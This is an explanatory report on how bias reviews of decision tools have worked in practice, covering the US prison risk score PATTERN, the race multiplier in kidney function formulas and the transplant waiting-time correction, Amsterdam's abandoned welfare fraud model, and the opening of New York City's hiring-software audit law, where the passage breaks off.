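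The consultants started work in August 2020 and checked the data and computer code behind the score. Their first review, the Office of Justice Programs' *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, came out in January 2021 and reported discrepancies in how the developers had defined, coded and scored the items. The Bureau corrected misprinted points on its forms, but the Department put off recalculating the weights until it had consulted experts.

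Version 1.3 is the score rebuilt with corrected data. The National Institute of Corrections' *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) gives its AUC as 0.75 to 0.79. The Bureau began using it in May 2022, 16 months after the first review reported the errors. In January 2026, GAO described it as the most recent version.

Rebuilding the tool did not reduce the racial gaps. The reviewers ran the same test on the data behind version 1.2 and got similar results, so the coding errors had not caused the disparity. According to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*, the Department said the new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the problem.

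Instead, the Attorney General raised the cut-off between low and medium risk on both general sheets in April 2022. This made more people eligible for the extra credits, including a larger share of minority prisoners. The National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023) reports that racial disparities in eligibility narrowed in every comparison except between white and Hispanic women, where the disparity stayed the same. But moving the cut-off did not change anyone's score, so people with equal scores still reoffended at different rates.

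Overprediction has since grown for Black prisoners. It rose from 6.9 points for Black women released in fiscal year 2018 to 7.9 points for those released in fiscal year 2019, and it also worsened for Black men. For Hispanic men, it fell from about 6 points to 4.3. The reviewers suggest that changing arrest patterns may have contributed, but the score already overpredicted for Black women in the data used to develop it.

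### Why the government has not adjusted scores by race

The simplest statistical corrections would be to subtract points from Black prisoners' scores or to give each racial group its own scoring sheet. Either would be disparate treatment by the government, which US courts allow only if the policy is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. Few policies pass this test. Courts judge distinctions by sex less strictly, so PATTERN's separate sheets for men and women are easier to defend.

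The reviewers' own reasons are mainly statistical. They cite the conflict between definitions of fairness and note that professional testing standards do not require exact parity. They also have to consider five racial and ethnic groups, whereas most research compares two. They call the overprediction their leading concern but say there are "no simple solutions".

The experts and advocates whom the Department consulted in 2022 suggested changes that would not use race, such as predicting reconviction instead of rearrest. The Bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 to collect the necessary data, but GAO reported in January 2026 that it was too soon to tell whether the effort would succeed. Reconviction would leave out arrests that did not lead to conviction, but it would still depend on whom the police catch.

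Another suggestion was to give old convictions less weight. Black men's general scores at their last assessment were 13 points higher on average than white men's. The review's figures imply that criminal record accounts for about half of that difference, and age for about 30%. Giving old convictions less weight would change one of the largest sources of the gap. But it would make the score fairer without making it less accurate only if those convictions are less predictive than their current points imply. Other proposals were to add more items that prisoners can change, reconsider the overlapping items on prison discipline, and try other statistical models. None of these suggestions has yet led to a new version.

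### Independence and missed years

The two main consultants, Rhys Hester of Clemson University and Ryan Labrecque of the research institute RTI International, come from outside government. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2023) presented *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* as the first external validation of PATTERN. But the Department pays for the reviews and publishes them, and the Bureau, which is part of the Department, supplies the data. In addition, the December 2021 review both introduced version 1.3 and tested it. The Attorney General decides whether to act on the findings.

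Despite these ties, the consultants have reported serious errors and a worsening disparity. They also publish counts by race, category and outcome, which let outsiders calculate measures the consultants did not choose. GAO is independent of the Department, but for racial disparity it relied on the consultants' figures.

The Act has weaker requirements for what must happen after the review. It sets no numerical limit on disparity, so the Attorney General can comply with the duty to publish while the gap grows. In *Delorenzo v. Nunley* (2025), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Virginia dismissed a prisoner's claim that PATTERN did not comply with the law.

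The reviews of PATTERN have not been yearly. The Bureau of Prisons lists reviews from January 2021, December 2021, March 2023 and August 2024, so the last two each came more than a year after the one before. The list had no later review as of January 2026, and none appears to have come out since. GAO nevertheless wrote that the Department had validated the score annually, as the Act requires. The Department's separate duty to report to Congress each year on the Act expired in 2025, and GAO has asked Congress to consider extending it. The Bureau of Prisons (2026) set up an office in September to oversee how it carries out the Act, but its announcement does not mention PATTERN.

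The missing review matters more than the earlier ones because it was to be the first to include people who had a PATTERN score while they were in prison. All four published reviews tested PATTERN on people released before the Bureau began using it, with scores that the consultants calculated afterwards from old records. Those scores can differ from the Bureau's own because, for example, the Bureau counts people on a waiting list for high school equivalency classes as enrolled, while the tested version does not. Results for the next group, released in the year to September 2020, would also have been harder to interpret because the pandemic affected both early releases and arrests.

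## The race adjustment in kidney tests and the correction of waiting lists

For about two decades, American laboratories multiplied Black patients' kidney test results by a fixed number. This made their kidneys look healthier and could delay their joining the waiting list for a transplant. In 2023 the national transplant network ordered hospitals to find the patients on their lists who had lost waiting time this way and restore it.

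### How a blood test becomes an estimate

Doctors judge how well kidneys work by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of fluid they filter each minute. Measuring it directly means injecting a tracer and following its removal for hours, so laboratories usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles release steadily. Creatinine builds up when the kidneys filter less. Adults under 60 normally have an eGFR above 90, according to *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate (eGFR)* (Poff, 2022), a briefing for the transplant network's board. People with an eGFR below 15 eventually need a transplant or dialysis, which filters the blood artificially.

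A muscular person can have high creatinine and healthy kidneys. The formulas therefore include age and sex, which partly stand in for muscle, and the older ones also included race. For men with creatinine above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, a widely used formula from 2009 is

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

A 54-year-old white man with a creatinine of 3.6 gets an estimate of about 18. A Black man of the same age with the same test result gets 18 × 1.159, or about 20.9.

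The multiplier came from studies that compared creatinine with directly measured GFR. In 1999 Andrew Levey and colleagues reported that, among 1,628 people with kidney disease, Black participants had a measured GFR about 18% higher, on average, than other participants with similar test results. A later version of their formula used a multiplier of 1.21, and the 2009 formula, fitted to data on more than 8,000 people, used 1.159.

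The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle on average. Chi-yuan Hsu and colleagues tested this in 2021 and found that accounting for body composition and other influences on creatinine did not remove the difference. The difference was real in the groups studied, but nobody had established its cause. Critics also objected that race is a social category, and that the same multiplier applied to a slight woman and a heavily built man if both were Black.

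### Why a small difference could cost years

In the United States, a patient can join the kidney waiting list at any time, but waiting time begins only when eGFR is 20 or less, or when dialysis starts. People with more waiting time generally get offers sooner. In the example above, the white man's eGFR of 18 is low enough for him to start accruing waiting time, but the Black man's eGFR of 20.9 is not.

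With the multiplier, a Black patient reached 20 only when the unadjusted estimate had fallen to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. If kidney function falls by 2 points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.3 takes about 16 months, and a slower decline takes longer. The higher estimate could also delay the referral that leads to a place on the list, and patients whose doctors never referred them accumulated no waiting time.

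### The 2021 formula and where its errors fall

The National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force in 2020 to reconsider race in these formulas. In 2021 it recommended a new formula without race. For the same range of creatinine in men, it is

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

A 54-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.6 now gets a result of about 19.2, whatever his race. This is between the two old results because the researchers fitted a single formula to data from both groups.

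Lesley Inker and colleagues, who developed it, compared the formulas' estimates with measured GFR in about 4,000 other people. The table shows the median error in each group.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier left out | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

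The typical error stayed about the same size for Black participants but changed direction, and it grew for everyone else. The gap between the two groups' median errors widened from 3.2 points to 7.5, so by that measure the formula without race performs less equally across the groups. With every version, at least 85% of estimates fell within 30% of the measured value, but that standard is too loose to reveal errors of this size. Most participants had much healthier kidneys than people awaiting a transplant, for whom the errors would usually be smaller in points.

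Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the estimate is used. An estimate that is too high harms someone who needs a transplant, but one that is too low can keep a patient from getting a useful drug. US prescribing rules advise against metformin, a common diabetes drug, when eGFR is below 30. For men aged 54, the change of formula lowers a Black patient's estimate from 32 to about 29 and raises a white patient's from 29 to about 31. The Black patient may lose a drug that his kidneys could handle, and the white patient may get one that his kidneys clear too slowly.

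The new equation also changes who is diagnosed. An eGFR below 60 for more than three months indicates chronic kidney disease. A 54-year-old Black man whose estimate was 62 under the old equation now gets about 57, which could lead to earlier treatment or an unnecessary diagnosis. A white man of the same age whose estimate rises from 58 to 61 may lose a diagnosis he needs.

Measuring cystatin C would ease this conflict. Like creatinine, it is a substance in the blood that indicates kidney function, but it depends less on muscle. Inker and colleagues found that a formula using both substances, without race, was more accurate than one using either alone and had smaller differences between groups. But the formula requires an extra test and cannot be applied to old records that contain only creatinine.

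### The order to restore waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for distributing donated organs. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), a non-profit organisation, has run it under a federal contract. From 27 July 2022 the network barred hospitals from using race-based estimates for its purposes. The ban did not correct the records of Black patients whose waiting time had already started late, so the board voted unanimously that December to order a correction. The order took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* (2023).

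The network first planned to make the correction voluntary. Most commenters wanted it compulsory, because otherwise a patient's chances would depend on whether the hospital chose to take part. The final order required every kidney programme to review its whole list and apply for the correction for each eligible patient by 3 January 2024.

A patient qualified if the network's records listed them as Black or African American and an old test had put their eGFR above 20 when a formula without race would have put it at 20 or below. Someone whose estimate fell from 22 to 19 under the new formula qualified, but someone whose estimate fell from 14 to 11 did not, because the original estimate was already below 20. Patients on dialysis could also qualify if an earlier test showed that they should have started gaining waiting time before dialysis began.

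Hospitals could prove a claim with a dated laboratory report that showed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Many large laboratories had printed their reports this way. Otherwise, the hospital could submit the old result with a new calculation, using any formula that left out race. The network then moved the start of the patient's waiting time back to the date of the test.

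For a 54-year-old man, an unadjusted estimate of 19.5 under the 2009 formula becomes about 20.8 under the 2021 formula. A Black patient could therefore gain waiting time based on an old report, even though the newer formula would have placed him above the threshold.

The correction could also give patients waiting time from before they joined the list. Other patients who are not on dialysis get no time from before registration, however low their eGFR. According to Poff, some committee members objected that doctors refer patients of every race too late. Others replied that the inflated estimate could itself have caused the late referral. The order adopted the second view for everyone who met the test, without requiring proof that the formula had delayed their referral.

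### How many patients gained, and what changed

In the first six months, 506 patients with corrected waiting times received a kidney, according to UNOS. Over the first year, hospitals obtained corrections for 32% of Black candidates' listings, according to an analysis by Jesse Schold reported by CU Anschutz. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had received corrections, according to a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that HealthDay (2026) summarises. They gained a median of 1.7 years of waiting time credit, and 51,061 years in all. The mean gain was about 2.4 years, well above the median because some patients gained far more than most. The usual wait for a kidney is three to five years, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

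Khazanchi and colleagues estimated the effect from records on 181,314 transplant candidates. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a policy and measures any jump when the policy begins. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. The rate then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, but it fell equally fast among other candidates, so the decline does not show that the correction was wearing off.

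Two further results make it more likely that the correction caused the rise. First, ConsultantLive reports that transplants from dead donors increased among Black candidates both before and after dialysis, while transplants from living donors did not change significantly. Waiting time affects who is offered a kidney from a dead donor, whereas living donors usually choose the recipient. Second, there was no significant change among candidates of other races. However, this was not a randomised trial, and another change in early 2023 that affected mainly Black candidates could have contributed.

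Moving some people up a queue ordinarily moves others down. Black candidates made up 31.1% of the sample, so if the number of kidneys had been fixed, their gain would have meant about 2.4 fewer transplants per 1,000 listings for other candidates. The study instead estimated a rise of 0.6, too small to distinguish from no change. A growing supply of kidneys probably softened the effect. Total transplants increased from 49,296 in the two years before the July 2022 ban to 54,621 in the two years after it, according to *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024), which the network commissioned.

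The network's own figures point the same way but are harder to interpret, because the period after the ban also includes the correction.

| Outcome | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients' share of all kidney transplants | 28.4% | 30.2% |
| Black recipients who had their transplant before dialysis | 11.5% | 15.0% |
| Chance of a dead donor's kidney within a year of listing: Black | 23.7% | 26.9% |
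| The same chance: white | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| The same chance: Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% |

Asian patients' chance of a transplant within a year rose as much as Black patients' did, though neither policy targeted Asian patients. Deaths on the waiting list fell from 5.1 to 4.3 per 100 patient-years among Black candidates, but also fell in every other group. Li therefore cautions that the policy may not explain the fall in deaths.

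### Patients the correction missed

Missing laboratory records were the main obstacle at one transplant centre. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom the centre had identified as eligible for extra waiting time. Only 109 (40%) received it. Another 104 had no suitable test result on file, and the remaining 61 had already left the list, received a transplant or died. Patients who received no extra time were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis, taken too late to show when their eGFR first fell to 20.

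The patients with usable records gained between one month and 21 years of waiting time. A missing report could therefore deprive someone of years of credit, and people who had changed doctors often or seen few specialists would presumably find it hardest to produce one. The order also did not help people whom no hospital had put on the list, although they could claim lost time if they registered later and still had the records.

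Hospitals still had to check new patients after the 2024 deadline, but they did not always tell them the result. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (Poff, 2025) set out stricter rules proposed by the network's minority affairs committee. Hospitals would need written procedures for confirming a patient's race and searching for old results, and would have to tell every patient whether the hospital had applied on their behalf. The new rules took effect on 10 September 2025, according to OPTN's document of the same title (2025). Hospitals had a year to notify patients who had registered since the original deadline. Several committees had opposed this retrospective requirement, saying it would burden staff.

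The reliance on recorded race remains a weakness, because a hospital need not review a patient listed as white even if a laboratory once applied the multiplier to that patient's tests.

### Lawsuits over lost time

Patients have sued over the old formula and delays in correcting its effects. Dexter Welch, a Black man in Tennessee, gained 2,417 days of waiting time, more than six and a half years, after Vanderbilt University Medical Center found a test from 2011. By then he had been inactive on the list for about a year, so he could not benefit immediately. He sued the hospital and UNOS under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars race discrimination by recipients of federal funds.

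In February 2025 the judge ruled for UNOS on that claim, according to a case summary by Midpage (2025). The judge held that the government pays UNOS for services under a contract, which is different from giving it financial assistance. Vanderbilt still faced the discrimination claims. It argued that the multiplier was standard medical practice and that it did not intend to discriminate, and the judge left that dispute for trial.

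In February 2026, a federal judge in Georgia allowed another Title VI claim against UNOS to proceed (Law360, *Holt v. United Network for Organ Sharing et al*). In Washington State, a veteran alleged that a hospital had been slow to tell him he should move up the list. The defendants argued that he had sued too late because he knew his eGFR in 2017, but his lawyer said he had not known about the multiplier then (Lloyd, 2024, *Black veteran nearly died waiting for kidney because of ‘racist’ policy*). The Tennessee judge accepted a similar argument from Welch. These cases concern harm that a corrected waiting-list date cannot undo, such as extra years on dialysis.

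### The general duty in 45 CFR 92.210

The transplant order dealt with one formula, but a broader federal regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, covers any tool that health providers receiving federal funds use to support clinical decisions, from a paper flowchart to an AI model. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in May 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act.

The regulation has three paragraphs. CustomsMobile's unofficial copy, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, includes the first two. Under paragraph (a), a provider "must not discriminate" through such tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Paragraph (b) creates an "ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure any of those traits. Paragraph (c) requires the provider to make reasonable efforts to reduce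 the risk of discrimination from each tool it identifies. Paragraph (a) took effect in July 2024, and providers had until 1 May 2025 to comply with (b) and (c).

The regulation allows some uses of race, sex and age. The 2021 kidney formula still includes age and sex, so a hospital has to consider whether using the formula creates a risk of discrimination, but it does not have to stop using it. Paragraph (b) leaves a large gap because it would not require a hospital to identify a tool that predicts cost in place of medical need if the tool uses only neutral inputs, although the general ban could still apply.

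In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down gender identity provisions in the 2024 rule, and HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rule's other provisions "remain in force". HHS appears not to have announced any enforcement action under section 92.210.

In July 2026 HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations, effective immediately and without inviting public comment, as LeadingAge (2026) reports. The rule did not repeal section 92.210, but it may make HHS less willing to act against a tool that harms one racial group without using race, because section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination from Title VI. A formula with an explicit race multiplier is easier to challenge as disparate treatment.

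### Why the transplant order was easier to enforce

The network knew that patients had lost waiting time because laboratories had applied a published multiplier to their results. Hospitals could therefore recalculate an old result in minutes and use the date of the test to determine how much time to restore. They did not have to investigate a hidden model or argue about how much of a disparity was justified. The committees considered giving every affected patient the same credit but rejected the idea because individual losses varied so much.

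The network also controlled the waiting list and could change a patient's date itself once a hospital sent the evidence. Programme directors had to sign a statement that their review was complete, and the network could refer those who failed to comply to its disciplinary committee. Poff estimated that the network's contractor would need 490 hours to set up the process and 375 to run it, not counting the hospitals' work.

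The network could verify every application it received, but it had no full list of Black candidates to check for patients a hospital had overlooked. Some committee members had wanted hospitals to submit such a list, showing who was eligible, but that would have required another round of public comment. To avoid the delay, the committees settled for the signed statement.

Section 92.210 requires a hospital to find the tools, decide whether each one discriminates and choose a remedy, but there is no common test for any of these steps. The hospital does not have to report the results to HHS, so HHS would usually learn of a failure only through a complaint or an investigation.

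## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, reviewed before launch

Most of the reviews described so far came after a system had been affecting people for years. Amsterdam reviewed Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, before using it on real cases. The model passed its main bias test after a correction, but it showed a different bias in a live pilot, and the city abandoned it.

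Dutch cities had reason to be careful with fraud detection models. From 2013 to 2019, the national tax authority used a self-learning model to flag childcare benefit applications as possible fraud, according to *AI Debris* (2026). *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that the authority treated dual nationality as a risk factor. The tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and pushed many families into debt. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. A court in The Hague had already stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law behind it did not adequately protect privacy, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025).

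### How the model chose applications

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check every welfare application and pass doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The story first appeared in MIT Technology Review as part of a joint investigation with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

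The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It predicted savings of €2.4 million a year. Officials also hoped to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much benefit has to repay the excess, as Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains.

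The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", which covers honest mistakes as well as fraud. City officials admitted that this label was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

Smart Check used 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for group membership, such as postcode. They chose an explainable boosting machine, which largely adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see what raised or lowered a score. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. An investigator then checked whether the flag was justified, and another member of staff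 made the final decision on the benefit.

### Reviews the law required and reviews the city chose

The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists several assessments, and the journalists found others.

| Review | Status |
|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment, with advice from the city's data protection officer | Required by the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for high-risk uses of personal data |
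| Human rights and algorithms impact assessment (IAMA) | Chosen by the city |
| AI impact assessment and ethical guide | Chosen by the city |
| Bias tests of the model and of caseworkers | Chosen by the city |
| Advice from the consulting firm Deloitte and university researchers | Chosen by the city |
| Consultation with welfare recipients | The GDPR calls for the views of affected people "where appropriate" but gives them no veto |

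Discrimination was already illegal, but no law required a particular bias test. The government had described the IAMA to the lower house of parliament as a tool to make existing law easier to apply (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The EU's AI Act is set to make the IAMA compulsory, according to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026).

The data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. They dropped some inputs, including age, in response to its criticism. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications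 were fraudulent.

### The first bias

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. This is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in that group. The false positive rate divides only by those who did not merit investigation. The city reasoned that a needless investigation is a burden that groups should bear equally.

The city tested Smart Check on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The May 2022 results showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. That same month, the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned that bias often arises when models use sensitive information such as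 age or gender, but Smart Check was biased without using either.

Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the first three measures, but the model's flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data merited investigation. Because these base rates differ so much, the measures conflict, as they did for COMPAS.

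The city's chosen measure can hide unequal treatment of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 600 people in the first group and 300 in the second do not merit investigation. If the model wrongly flags 90 people in each group, the false positive share is 9% in both. But an applicant who does not merit investigation has a 15% chance of being flagged in the first group and a 30% chance in the second.

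The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before automating a task. The caseworkers were biased too, but they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each old record counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had merited investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to everyone else.

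Suppose the training data contain 1,000 investigations, half of them of people with a Western nationality, and the two possible outcomes are equally common. For each combination of nationality and outcome, a common method takes the number of records expected if the two were unrelated (here 250) and divides it by the actual number.

| Nationality and outcome | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
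| Western, merited investigation | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| Western, did not | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, merited investigation | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |
| Non-Western, did not | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |

The model's inputs exclude nationality but include whether a person has had several addresses. Suppose 80% of the non-Western group and 20% of the Western group have had several addresses, and that this has no connection with errors among people of the same background. Without weights, 280 of the 500 people with several addresses merited investigation (56%), compared with 220 of the other 500 (44%). A model with a cut-off of 50% would flag everyone with several addresses, and so 80% of the non-Western group. With the weights, the rate is 50% whether or not people have had several addresses, so addresses no longer help the model predict who merits investigation. Staff need to know people's nationality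 to calculate the weights, but not to score new applicants.

In the city's tests, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, and the model seemed 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in how often flags were wrong grew. Parents caring full-time for children already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that difference grew too. The city missed the effect on parents because it had not tested for parenthood.

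Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of this kind of problem. He wrote to officials that equalising results by migration background could leave the model biased against groups such as migrant women, and that nobody would easily notice. Auditors can search for bias without a list of protected traits. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) examined a risk profile for student grants with an unsupervised tool, which looks for clusters of people whom a system treats differently.

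### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at its main task of finding applications that deserved investigation. Because Smart Check had replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

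Some of the reversal may be due to chance, but Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men, a 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 15% of the time. The decline in performance is harder to dismiss as chance, because the tests had indicated a clear improvement.

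Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It shelved the whole project in autumn 2024, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

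### Why the correction did not carry over to new applicants

Reweighting corrects for a pattern in old records, so it helps only if new applicants show the same pattern. Suppose an uncorrected model wrongly flags 14% of Western and 18% of non-Western applicants in old data, and reweighting brings both rates to 16% by adding two points to the Western rate and subtracting two from the non-Western rate. If the uncorrected model would wrongly flag 16% of both groups among new applicants, the same shifts would produce rates of 18% for Western and 14% for non-Western applicants.

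New applicants might differ for several reasons. The mix of people applying can change, which statisticians call covariate shift. The link between a trait and the outcome can also change, and *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) notes that selective labels can make it seem to have changed when it has not. Amsterdam had full results only for people staff had chosen to investigate. If caseworkers investigated people with several addresses only when something else also looked wrong, the records would exaggerate the link between addresses and errors, and weights based on them would be wrong for ordinary applicants.

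The same selection made the cut-off far too low. More than half of the training records were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. If 7% is the true share and the model was calibrated on data in which the share was 50%, a score at the 0.56 cut-off means odds of 0.56 / 0.44, or 1.27, in the training data. Among real applicants, the odds would be 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.096, so the model would flag people who had only about a 9% chance of meriting investigation. To require a 56% probability in live use, the city would have needed a cut-off of about 0.94.

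Lighthouse Reports agrees that a higher cut-off could easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the new bias harder to explain. Its own audit was limited because privacy law barred the city from sharing individual records. The journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. When officials reran parts of the earlier analysis, the results did not match exactly, but the conclusions stayed the same. Even so, outsiders rarely learn this much about a public system. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of an employment agency, observes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems remain scarce.

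### Whether the reviews worked

Amsterdam found the faults in a short pilot and stopped before the model had scored many people, whereas the tax authority had used its childcare model for six years. The reviews could be credited with this, although most of them had approved the project. Before the results were in, the city stated in its register entry that Smart Check treated groups more equally than existing practice on almost all sensitive traits, and judged applications better than staff did. Live outcome data, broken down by group, exposed the problem. Those data led to a decision because Groot Wassink was willing to act on them, and he later said he would have struggled to justify continuing with a biased algorithm.

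The other reading is that the city should have listened to the Participation Council in March 2022, more than a year before the pilot. Arithmetic supports the council's point about proportion. If 3% of 1,600 applications are fraudulent, there are 48 to find. A model that caught all 48 and wrongly flagged 10% of the rest would also flag 155 innocent people, so about three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. The city could reply that it was also looking for costly mistakes, which are more common than fraud.

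Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, a page on a municipal platform, credits the council with "valuable input" on the design and use of the algorithm but does not mention that the council asked the city to stop. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, found the same kind of omission in 22 documents about three American systems. Agencies recorded comments that fitted their categories, such as suggestions about design, and filtered out demands not to deploy a system.

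The council would have objected to the model's purpose even if the model had worked, so the pilot's failure does not prove that objection right. Stopping the pilot also left bias in welfare checks, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said that welfare recipients had always considered the old process discriminatory. Still, the council judged the risk more accurately than the experts who approved the model, and following its advice would have spared applicants the pilot and saved part of the cost.

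### Later decisions in the Netherlands

In March 2025 Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said of using AI to evaluate applicants, "We're not going to do that anymore." Other Dutch cities had already withdrawn similar systems. Rotterdam suspended a model that, as van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe, rated a struggling non-Dutch mother among its highest risks. Nissewaard dropped its algorithm after the research institute TNO found the supplier's use of it hard to check, according to a government answer to the Dutch House of Representatives.

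Amnesty International wants a ban on all government risk profiling, and van Trigt (2026), in *Amnesty International*, reports strikingly little evidence that such algorithms work. A ban would not address human bias. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*, reports that an internal analysis at UWV, the national benefits agency, found that its fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The agency's board had held the analysis since the previous December.

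De Zwart suggested that Amsterdam build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. The national benefits service already uses an algorithm to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit and offer them help. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted personal guidance, most of whom the service had found through the algorithm, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026). But in May 2025 the Court of Audit warned that the service's abuse investigators could read the notes from the guidance conversations. As of December 2026 the service was still using the algorithm and had not entered it in the public register.

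## New York City's bias audits for hiring software

Since 5 July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote, and publication of the results. It was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software. Because the results must be public, researchers have been able to count the employers that published audits and check the figures, which gives unusually direct evidence of what mandatory audits achieve.

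### Which tools the law covers and what employers must publish

The law covers tools based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods, but only if they "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. A score that counts for 40% of a decision is therefore covered if an interview and work experience count for 30% each, but not if the interview counts for 50%.

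The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the tool. The auditor calculates the share of each group that moves forward or, if the tool scores applicants, the share with a score above the median. Each group's impact ratio is its share divided by the share for the group with the highest one. Rules from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023), which enforces the law, require these figures by sex and by the racial and ethnic categories in federal employment reports. Auditors must also report on combinations such as Hispanic women, so a full audit has up to 23 ratios.

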